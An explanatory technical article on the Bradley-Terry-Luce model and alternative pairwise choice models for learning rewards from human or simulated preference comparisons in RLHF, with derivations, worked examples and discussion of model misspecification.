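# Bradley-Terry-Luce and other pairwise choice models for simulated human feedback in reinforcement learning

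## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why the human is often simulated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer defined beforehand. Most commonly, a person picks the better of two examples of behaviour. Researchers first used RLHF mainly on control problems such as simulated robots and video games. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the method became widely known through the release of ChatGPT, and developers of language models now use it as one of several training stages.

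### The setting

The *agent* is the system that acts. At each step it is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. A *reward* is a number for each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run (many researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1). Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with a high expected return.

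In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) gave participants a driving game small enough to follow by hand. A vehicle moves around a map. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin collected adds 1, and reaching the red goal marker adds 50 and ends the game. The state is the vehicle's position and what is left on the map, and the action is the next move. A *segment* is a short sequence of states and actions, and its *partial return* is the sum of the rewards within it. For example, three moves that pick up one coin have a partial return of −2, and three moves over empty road have a partial return of −3.

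Chatbots fit the same vocabulary, a little awkwardly. Lambert's example is a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer bluntly tells the user to practise the slides and stop overthinking, while the other sympathises, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. The state is the user's message and the action is the entire answer. The run ends after that answer, because the next message comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the chatbot wrote. The whole answer therefore gets one reward, with nothing to add up. Developers also have no rulebook to read the reward from, so they ask people.

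### The learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. The agent acts under its current policy, and a program shows a person two clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long. The person picks one, marks them as equally good, or says they can't be compared. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently.

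The program stores each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$. Its first two entries are the segments that the person saw, and the label $\mu$ records their verdict. The label is $(1,0)$ if the person chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ if they chose the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. Pairs that the person could not compare are left out.

Next comes the fitting. The learner has a candidate reward function $\hat r$, usually a neural network, and needs some way to test it against the labels. For that it needs a *choice model*, a rule that gives the probability that a person picks one option over another. Write $P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \mid \hat r)$ for the probability that someone with reward $\hat r$ picks the first clip. The learner then adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

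$$
\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big[\, \mu(1)\,\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \mid \hat r) \;+\; \mu(2)\,\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1 \mid \hat r) \Big].
$$

The loss measures how badly the candidate reward $\hat r$ predicted the answers. A pair adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ if $\hat r$ gave a 90% probability to the clip the person chose, and 2.30 if it gave that clip only 10%. A tie pulls the prediction towards 50%. Minimising the total over clear choices finds the reward under which the recorded answers are most probable.

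Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this loss is "under-specified" until someone chooses $P$. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, in which the probability of picking an option is the logistic function of its score minus the other option's score. For clips of behaviour, the score is normally the partial return.

Once the reward $\hat r$ has been fitted, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect more of it. With language models, developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The loop then repeats with clips from the improved agent, because a better agent reaches states that no earlier clip contained. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely.

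### Why experimenters replace the person

Human labels for a single training run are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game take about five hours and cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing. But research on methods needs many runs. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried two algorithms with six kinds of answerer and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 120 training runs on a single task. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 labels a run from people for their simulated robots. At that number and four seconds a label, people would need about 93 hours of continuous work to label all 120 runs, and testing a changed algorithm would require new labels.

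Preference data costs more for language models. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls data collection a "critical bottleneck".

Experimenters therefore often use a *simulated teacher*, a program that answers comparison questions in place of a human, using a reward known to the experimenter. It answers at once and applies the same rule on every run, which people do not. In the 2017 experiments, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, and the irregularity is visible in the learning curve of a hopping robot. On another robot task, human labels clearly outperformed the program's, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer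 a robot that stood upright. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) used a program to label every pair among up to 324 recorded runs, or up to 52,326 comparisons, "to enhance scalability and reproducibility".

Probably the most important reason to simulate the human is that the true reward is then known. A real person's reward function is unknown, so nobody can measure how much of it a policy trained on that person's answers obtains. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and the evidence of success is a video. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter hides the reward from the learner, lets it see only the answers, and afterwards scores the trained policy by its true return. Lee and colleagues divide that return by the return of an agent that saw the reward directly, so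 a score of 1 means the policy did as well as that agent. Chatbots have no built-in reward to hide, so experimenters often take a reward model already trained on human data and treat its outputs as the true human judgement. Such a model is called a *gold reward model*.

Christiano and colleagues tested how well the program substitutes for people by training with labels from each. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except for the upright robot. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and their results were often similar to those from 40% fewer program labels. These results are reassuring up to a point, but each human curve is a single run, while the simulated curves average three or five, and the program never made an error.

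### The choice model enters twice

A simulated experiment contains two choice models. The *answering model* produces the labels, and the *learning model* is the $P$ in the learner's loss. The experimenter picks both when the teacher is simulated. With real people, the answering model is whatever mental process produces their answers, so the experimenter picks only the learning model. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the learning model and the process that produced the labels.

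Suppose a person sees the two replies to the panicking speaker many times and picks the warm one 80% of the time. A learner with a BTL loss converts that frequency into a score gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. But perhaps the person always prefers the warm reply and presses the wrong button one time in five. The frequency would then be 80% whether the preference was slight or overwhelming, so the 1.39 would be an artefact of the formula. The error is harmless for this one pair, since the warm reply still scores higher. It matters when the learner has to compare the sizes of gaps, as it does whenever an agent gives up some reward now for more later.

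If the simulated teacher and the learner use the same choice model, the experiment tests the learner under its own assumption and can't reveal any of this. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is a current example. Its simulated teacher is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The teacher scores two responses, converts the scores into a probability with the BTL formula and draws a choice at random with that probability. The learner, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, fits its own reward with the same formula. The same simulator then grades the trained model by the average probability that it would choose that model's responses over those of the untrained baseline. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new algorithm matched a conventional one that had 200,000.

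The comparison between algorithms seems fair, since all of them used the same learning model. Asghari and colleagues also argue that a simulator much larger than the learner makes choices far more complex than the learner's own behaviour, which should help the result carry over to people. But that argument is about the reward behind the answers. The noise in the answers still has exactly the shape assumed in the learning model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the tenfold saving would remain if human noise had another shape. Christiano and colleagues note that Wilson and colleagues did something similar in 2012, drawing their "synthetic" feedback from the same Bayesian model they then used for learning.

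In work on reconstructing objects from scattered waves, Colton and Kress call it an "inverse crime" to generate synthetic data and invert them with the same model, and they warn that this makes the inversion trivial. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, partly defends the practice with the example of locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Even when the correct model is used both to generate and to invert the data, a measurement at one frequency fits infinitely many positions, and a second frequency is needed to identify the right one. Using the same model on both sides can therefore reveal when the data are insufficient to determine the answer. Likewise, if a reward learner fails on answers simulated with its own choice model, a better choice model will not fix the problem.

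Wirgin's other calculation covers the case where the fitted model has a different form from the true relation. Suppose the true relation is quadratic, $a_1\varphi + a_2\varphi^2$, and the analyst fits a straight line, $a_1\varepsilon$. The analyst gets exactly one answer, $\varepsilon = \varphi + (a_2/a_1)\varphi^2$, with a relative error of $|(a_2/a_1)\varphi|$. The analyst cannot detect this error from the fit, and its size depends on how large the neglected term is. The practical question about the BTL model is how large the neglected term is in human choices.

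Many experiments use different choice models for the simulated teacher and the learner, sometimes without emphasizing it. For example, the learner trained with the error-free program of 2017 assumed BTL noise plus a 10% chance of a random answer. Lee and colleagues deliberately vary the teacher and keep the learner's BTL loss fixed. Their learners often did poorly with a teacher that answered by the BTL formula and fairly well with one that never erred, although only the first teacher matched the loss. Wrong labels hurt learning even when the learner models the errors correctly. A fair test of misspecification therefore has to change the shape of the noise while keeping its amount roughly constant. The simulator in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), built for ranking language models, at least isolates the departure from the BTL formula by using a single parameter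 to add a cyclic pattern to the choice probabilities. The parameter ranges from 0, which gives pure BTL answers, to 4 in steps of 0.5.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical results give the most general answers, because a proof covers every case that meets its premises. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider people whose preferences depend on something the learner does not observe. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarises their proof that, in this case, a BTL fit to uniformly drawn pairs ranks options by how often they win on average, rather than by their expected value to people. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically that when answers do not follow the BTL model, a BTL fit gives more influence to the pairs that appear most often, unless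 the analyst corrects for it. Such proofs leave open whether people meet the premises, and often how large the damage is in practical tasks.

Because researchers know the true reward in a simulation, they can measure how much return the trained policy loses when the simulated feedback contains errors. These measurements cover only the types of error that researchers programmed and the tasks they chose.

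Only data from people can settle what the human answering model is. The reward is normally hidden, so an odd answer may be a mistake or an honest preference that the researcher did not anticipate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the reward through the rules of the driving game. They then showed some participants the quantities that a given choice model relies on, trained others to follow such a model, and for a third group changed only the wording of the question. Each intervention moved the answers significantly towards at least one of the choice models tested, though the reward stayed the same. The human answering model therefore depends partly on the interface, and a model that fits well in one study may not fit another that asks the question differently.

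## What the Bradley-Terry-Luce model assumes

In the BTL model, every option $i$ has a positive strength $v_i$, and a person picks option $i$ over option $j$ with a probability equal to $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$
P(i \succ j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j}.
$$

An option three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. Researchers in reward learning usually write the strengths as exponentials, $v_i = e^{\beta R_i}$, where $R_i$ is the option's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $v_i$ then gives the logistic form:

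$$
P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_i - R_j)}}.
$$

The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference in score affects the choice. When $\beta$ is zero, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and when it is very large, the option with the higher score is almost always chosen. The *odds* of $i$ over $j$ are the probability of picking $i$ divided by the probability of picking $j$. In the BTL model they equal $v_i/v_j$, so their logarithm, the *log-odds*, is $\beta(R_i - R_j)$.

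If three clips, A, B and C, have partial returns of 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, their strengths are $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e \approx 2.72$ and 1. A person who follows the model picks A over B with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72) \approx 0.73$. They pick B over C with the same probability, because the gap in returns is again 1, and A over C with probability $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$.

### Origins

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo (1929) published the model in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (*The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*), a paper about rating chess players. The paper starts from tournaments in which every player meets every other a fixed number of times and players are ranked by number of wins. Instead of counting wins, Zermelo looked for the strengths that made the recorded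 results most probable. Reward learners use the same principle when they minimise the cross-entropy loss. According to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001), statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until John Moon and Leo Moser drew their attention to it in the mid-1960s.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model again in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare products two at a time. Agresti (1992) writes their model in log-odds form and gives the example of wine-tasters comparing brands of chardonnay. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of use.

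In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce also derived the formula, from a rule he proposed for choices from sets of any size. He proved that anyone who obeys the rule must choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the set's total strength. Economists call the result the logit model, and psychologists often call it softmax choice.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) surveys other arguments for BTL and adds a new one. It defines a measure of simplicity for models of pairwise comparisons and proves that BTL scores highest on it under plausible constraints. Simplicity is a good reason to try a model first, but it isn't evidence about how people choose. The derivations from Luce's axiom and from noisy utilities are more useful here because both start from claims about the chooser that could be false.

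### Derivation from Luce's choice axiom

Let $P(i,S)$ be the probability that a person picks option $i$ when choosing one option from a set $S$ of two or more. This notation assumes that the person has *stable choice probabilities* for each set.

Luce's axiom relates choices from a large set to choices from a smaller one. If $i$ belongs to a smaller set $S'$ inside $S$, then

$$
P(i,S) = P(i,S') \times \sum_{j \in S'} P(j,S).
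$$

The sum on the right is the probability that the person's pick from $S$ is in $S'$. One can picture a person who first narrows the options to $S'$ and then chooses among them as if they were the only ones offered.

The derivation also needs *positivity*, which means that every option has some chance of winning in every set. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) explains that, with positivity, Luce's axiom is equivalent to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, where the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

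The formula now follows in three steps. Let $T$ be the set of all options and define $v_i = P(i,T)$, which positivity makes greater than zero. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, $P(i,S)/P(j,S) = v_i/v_j$ in every set $S$ that contains both options. And since the probabilities within $S$ must add up to one,

$$
P(i,S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.
$$

For a set of two, this is the BTL model. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, so the strengths need not add up to one, and we can use 7.39, 2.72 and 1 for the three clips. A person choosing among all three would pick A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. If C is removed, the odds of A over B remain 2.72 to 1, so the probability of A is again 0.73.

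Luce's axiom places no restriction on choice probabilities when people only ever see pairs, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out, and this is a problem for reward learning. Removing an option from a pair leaves nothing to choose between, so any probabilities satisfy the axiom. The axiom restricts them only through the assumption that the same person would have chosen consistently from larger sets.

### Derivation from noisy utilities

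The other derivation starts from an idea that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. Each option $i$ has a true utility $u_i$, but at the moment of choice the person perceives $u_i + X_i$, where $X_i$ is random noise, and picks the option with the highest perceived utility. The distribution of the noise determines the choice model.

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof, credited to Holman and Marley, that the double exponential distribution leads to Luce's formula. Under this distribution, now usually called the *Gumbel distribution*, the probability that $X$ is at most $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Its curve has a longer tail towards high values, and its standard deviation is about 1.28.

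The trick is to turn the choice into a race. Write $u_i = \ln v_i$ and $X_i = -\ln Y_i$. If $X_i$ has a Gumbel distribution, then $Y_i$ is an exponential waiting time, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. The perceived value $u_i + X_i$ equals $\ln(v_i/Y_i)$, so the option with the highest perceived value is the one with the smallest $Y_i/v_i$. That ratio is also an exponential waiting time, at rate $v_i$. It is as if every option had an alarm clock and the person picked whichever rang first. To find the probability that clock $i$ wins, multiply the density for its ringing at time $t$ by the probability that no other clock has rung yet, and add up over all times:

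$$
\int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-v_j t}\, dt = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}.
$$

With only clips A and B in the race, A's clock has a rate of 7.39 and B's a rate of 2.72, so A's clock rings first 73% of the time.

This proof uses five assumptions:

- Each option has a *fixed true utility*.
- The person picks the option with the *highest perceived value*.
- The noise is *independent* from option to option. The product inside the integral depends on this.
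- The noise has *equal spread* for every option.
- The noise has the *Gumbel shape*.

With $\beta$ included, the true utility is the score $R_i$ and the noise is divided by $\beta$, so its standard deviation is $1.28/\beta$. In the example, the standard deviation of the noise on each clip is larger than the gap of 1 between A and B, so an error rate of 27% is unsurprising.

The model doesn't specify where the noise comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply it to people who label chatbot replies, and assume that each labeller is drawn at random from a population, has a personal bias about each reply and always acts on it. The 27% who prefer B to A would then give the same answer every time. But the formula is the same if each person's judgement varies from moment to moment and everyone prefers B 27% of the time. One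 label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases, although most people would call the minority answers disagreement in the first and mistakes in the second.

Sun and colleagues also clear up a possible inconsistency in BTL. The model depends only on the difference between the two noises in a pair, which must have a logistic distribution. The noise difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, and a sum of independent logistic variables isn't logistic. But these two differences aren't independent, because both contain the noise on B, so their sum can still be logistic.

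Yellott shows that some rather unnatural distributions other than the Gumbel also have logistic differences, so they give exactly the BTL probabilities for pairs. Once people also choose among three options, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's formula.

Yellott justifies the Gumbel noise with an example about drinks. Suppose a person chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If we replace each drink with $k$ identical copies, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel version guarantees this. It does so because the largest of $k$ independent Gumbel draws is also a Gumbel draw, shifted up by $\ln k$. The $k$ coffees together are therefore equivalent to one coffee with a utility $\ln k$ higher. The same is true of the teas and the milks, so the differences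 in utility stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities.

This argument rests on tidiness. Thurstone himself chose the normal distribution, which gives the probit model. Its predictions for pairs are almost identical to those of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. He called his choice provisional and suggested testing other shapes against data.

### Odds multiply along a chain

In the example, the odds of A over B are 2.72 and so are the odds of B over C. The odds of A over C are $2.72 \times 2.72 = 7.39$. This works for any three options, because $v_A/v_C = (v_A/v_B)(v_B/v_C)$, and it lets an analyst predict a comparison that nobody has made:

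$$
P(A \succ C) = \frac{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)}{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C) + P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)} = \frac{0.534}{0.534 + 0.072} = 0.88.
$$

In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. The log-odds for the steps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A add up to $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. The sum around any longer cycle is also zero, because every score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

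It follows that choice probabilities are transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, and by a wider margin than in either other comparison. Individual answers can still form a cycle. If a simulated teacher draws each answer independently, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability $0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.119 = 0.064$. The opposite cycle has probability $0.269 \times 0.269 \times 0.881 = 0.064$. About one in eight sets of three answers is therefore inconsistent, and the two directions are equally common. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm describe the cycle condition as allowing violations of transitivity as long as they are not systematic.

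The condition is also sufficient, so a BTL score exists exactly when it holds. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the result for any set of options linked by comparisons, directly or through other options, provided that no choice probability is zero or one. The proof assigns one option, C, a score of zero, and every other option a score equal to the sum of the log-odds along some path of comparisons from it to C. Two different paths can't give different scores, because following one path and then the other in reverse makes a cycle, and the log-odds around it sum to zero. The difference between two options' scores then equals their log-odds, as the model requires.

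Transitive preferences don't always fit the BTL model. Suppose a person picked clip A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 0.73. These preferences are transitive, but the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to about $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. BTL requires the sum to be zero, so no set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities. A BTL fit to equal numbers of each comparison would put neighbouring clips about 0.68 apart, predicting 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C. Xing finds a departure from the zero-sum condition in human votes on chatbots that is too large to be sampling noise.

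Only data in which the comparisons form a cycle can reveal such a failure. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give the example of a star design, common in experimental economics and psychology, in which people compare every option with one reference option and never with each other. Any choice probabilities from such an experiment fit the BTL model perfectly, so the fit is not evidence for the model. Adding one comparison between two of the other options makes the model testable.

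Sun and colleagues describe a public chatbot leaderboard that had 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, so its data contain many cycles. In a typical dataset for training a reward model, by contrast, each reply appears in only one comparison, so there are no cycles and each reply is connected to only one other. The learner can relate the scores of unconnected replies only because a neural network computes them from features that the replies share. A good fit to such data is evidence about the network and the features, but the data can't directly test the cycle condition.

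### What the choices do not determine

Choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. For example, returns of 102, 101 and 100 for clips A, B and C give the same probabilities as returns of 2, 1 and 0. The constant doesn't affect a single decision among the clips, but it may matter over a sequence of steps. If all clips from the driving game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have the same number of moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both partial returns in each pair equally, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Yet an agent that gains 1 point for every move, instead of losing 1, can collect more than the goal's 50 points by driving around forever. Comparing clips of different lengths would remove this ambiguity.

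Labellers usually compare chatbot replies to the same prompt. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that scores are comparable only between options connected by a chain of comparisons, so each prompt's scores have their own undetermined constant. A chatbot can choose among replies to one prompt without knowing this constant, but anyone using the scores to find which prompts it handles badly would need the constant and would be relying on the network to supply it.

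The model also cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, since only the product $\beta(R_i - R_j)$ appears in the formula. Returns of 20, 10 and 0 with $\beta = 0.1$ give the same probabilities as the original example. The model therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Learners set $\beta$ to 1 and fit a reward that includes the person's actual $\beta$ as a factor. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, unless the objective contains another term with its own scale. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point is one such term, so doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty.

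In a simulation the experimenter knows the reward, so they can set $\beta$, but its value means little without the units of the reward. In the driving game, a simulated teacher with $\beta = 1$ would make an error in 27% of comparisons between clips that differed by one coin. If the clips differed by the 50 points for the goal, the chance of an error would be about 2 in $10^{22}$. The Elo scale used in chess is a version of the same model with a different unit. On that scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, and clips A and B would be about 174 points apart.

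### Why errors reveal the size of a gap

Under the BTL model, errors become rarer as the reward gap between the two options grows. With $\beta = 1$, each additional point of difference multiplies the odds of a correct choice by 2.72.

| Gap in score | Probability of picking the better option | Expected errors in 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better option) | 0.50 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 269 |
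| 2 | 0.88 | 119 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.05 |

A learner reads the table in reverse: 269 errors in 1,000 mean a gap of about 1 point.

Now suppose that the teacher never errs and always prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. The answers would be the same whether the returns of A, B and C were 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0, or 2, 1.99 and 0. However many times the learner asked, it could learn only the order of the returns, not how far apart they are.

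Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick the best of several replies can distort the true reward in any way that preserves the ranking. But an agent choosing between uncertain outcomes also needs to know how far apart the returns are. Suppose one action always leads to clip B and another leads to clip A or C with equal probability. If A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, both actions are worth 1 on average. If the returns are 100, 1 and 0, the second action is worth 50, and if they are 2, 1.99 and 0, it is worth about half as much as the first. The ranking of the clips is the same in all three cases, so it can't determine which action is better. The frequency of errors can, because under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model it depends on the difference in return between the two clips being compared.

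In this sense the noise in the answers carries information, so a perfectly reliable teacher provides less information. Clips of behaviour partly avoid this problem because partial returns add up. If an error-free teacher prefers a clip containing A's events and C's events to one containing B's events twice, the learner learns that $R_A + R_C > 2R_B$. With enough varied combinations, such inequalities can determine the relative sizes of the returns quite well. This method does not work for single chatbot replies, because their rewards do not add up in this way.

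Large score gaps are hard to measure even when the model is correct. For a gap of 5, there is a 51% chance that the higher-scored option wins all of 100 comparisons, and the scores that best fit such a record are infinitely far apart. Zermelo faced a version of this problem, since a player who wins every game has no finite best-fitting strength. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, reports that the first half of Zermelo's paper concentrates on splitting tournaments into separate groups of players to establish the optimisation. Comparing both options with an intermediate one often helps. Log-odds add along a chain, so two comparisons with moderate error rates can measure a gap that is too large to measure directly. Without an intermediate option, the size of the fitted gap depends on when training stops or on any penalty the learner places on large scores.

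The larger worry is that labellers may make errors for reasons other than a small gap in value. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle falsehood may be much worse than an honest one, but if busy labellers miss the falsehood, they will choose each answer about half the time. The BTL learner will then assign the two answers about the same value.

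### The red bus and the blue bus

A standard counterexample to Luce's axiom concerns a commuter who takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which the commuter does not care about. Common sense suggests that the commuter will still take the car 50% of the time and will now take each bus 25% of the time.

Luce's axiom rules this out. The odds between the car and the red bus were 1 to 1, and the axiom requires them to stay 1 to 1 after the blue bus arrives. The two buses are equally attractive, so all three options end up with a probability of one third. This implies that a third of car trips would switch to the bus just because the company painted a bus. The common-sense answer violates the axiom because it raises the odds of car to red bus to 2 to 1, when the blue bus should be irrelevant to those odds.

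The derivation from noisy utilities assumes that the noise in each option's utility is independent, which is false here. Whatever makes the commuter dislike buses on a rainy morning applies to both buses, but independent noise gives them two separate chances to look better than the car. This did no harm in Yellott's example with the drinks because every drink had the same number of copies, whereas here only the bus has a copy.

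This form of the paradox disappears when people see only pairs. Car against red bus, car against blue bus and red bus against blue bus are all 50% choices, and equal scores fit them perfectly. The paradox would return if labellers ranked three or more replies at once and the learner applied Luce's formula to the whole set, as the usual extension of BTL to rankings does. If two of three replies were near-copies, the formula would then predict too few first places for the other one.

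Shared noise can also violate BTL when every choice is between two options. Yellott notes that noise common to all options cancels out of every comparison. Noise that only some options share cancels in some comparisons but not in others. Suppose the red bus has slightly better seats. The commuter's mood about buses cancels when the choice is between the two buses, so the better seats are enough for the red bus to win 99% of the time. The mood does not cancel against the car, and the seats raise the red bus's chance of winning only from 50% to 52%. The log-odds are then 4.60 for red bus over blue bus, 0 for blue bus over car, and $-0.08$ for car over red bus. They sum to 4.52 around the cycle, but BTL requires a sum of 0, so no BTL scores fit all three comparisons.

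Chatbot replies could easily behave like the buses. When two drafts differ only in one corrected figure, they are easy to compare, and nearly everyone will choose the corrected one. People will disagree more about two replies that differ in tone, length and structure, even if one is considerably more useful. A learner that assumes independent noise of equal spread will therefore estimate a larger improvement from the corrected figure than from the more useful reply.

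## Other models of a noisy choice between two options

The derivation of BTL from noisy utilities makes five assumptions about the person and the noise, and each alternative below drops at least one of them. All but the last still assume that options have scores. The choice among these models is separate from whether people score a clip by its partial return or by its regret, which is the expected return lost by taking the clip's actions instead of optimal ones.

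### A different noise curve

The mildest change keeps the scores and replaces only the logistic function:

$$
P(i \succ j) = F(R_i - R_j), \qquad F(-x) = 1 - F(x).
$$

$F$ is the *noise curve*, which turns a difference in scores into a choice probability. Statisticians call it the link function. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses this form to cover both classic models. A logistic $F$ gives BTL, and the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ gives Thurstone's *probit* model.

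The full version in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) is more general. In modern notation it is

$$
P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R_i - R_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_j}}\right),
$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise on option $i$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise on the two options. In the simplest case, which Thurstone recommended only for "rather coarse scaling", the correlation is zero and every option has the same $\sigma$. The denominator is then $1.414\,\sigma$ for every pair, so the probability depends on the gap alone.

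To compare probit with BTL, we can choose $\sigma$ so that both give the same probability at a gap of 1. This gives $F(x) = \Phi(0.616\,x)$.

| Gap in score | BTL | Probit | Errors in 1,000, BTL | Errors in 1,000, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.621 | 378 | 379 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 269 | 269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 119 | 109 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.968 | 47 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 6.7 | 1.0 |

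The curves are almost the same up to a gap of 2. They separate at larger gaps because the BTL error rate shrinks roughly like $e^{-x}$ and the probit error rate roughly like $e^{-0.19x^2}$, where $x$ is the gap. At a gap of 10, BTL predicts about 45 errors in a million answers and probit predicts fewer than one in a billion.

Telling BTL and probit apart at a gap of 2 would take several thousand labels. With $n$ answers, the observed frequency has a standard error of about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$, and the two predictions differ by 0.010, so they are two standard errors apart at about 4,000 answers. The experimenter needs about 7,700 answers for an 80% chance of rejecting BTL at the 5% level when probit is true. These totals assume that the experimenter knows the gap and has matched the curves exactly at a gap of 1. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for an entire robot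 run. At a gap of 5, a thousand answers should be enough, since BTL predicts about seven errors and probit one.

Cattelan mentions a proposal by Stern (1990) that gives curves between BTL and probit by replacing the exponential waiting times behind BTL with gamma-distributed ones. In terms of the alarm clocks, the person picks the option whose clock is first to ring $r$ times. This is BTL when $r = 1$, and a best-of-three contest in which each ring is a BTL comparison when $r = 2$. As $r$ grows, the curve approaches probit, once the scores have been rescaled.

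The *constant-error model* changes the curve much more. The person gives the wrong answer with the same probability $p$ however large the gap is:

$$
P(i \succ j) = 1 - p \quad \text{if } R_i > R_j, \qquad 0 < p < \tfrac12.
$$

Computer scientists use this model to study sorting with unreliable comparisons. According to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), a comparison with error rate $p$ carries $1 - h(p)$ bits of information, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, and reliably sorting a long list takes at least $1/(1 - h(p))$ times as many comparisons as with an error-free judge. At an error rate of 10%, each comparison carries 0.53 bits, so sorting the list takes at least 1.88 times as many comparisons.

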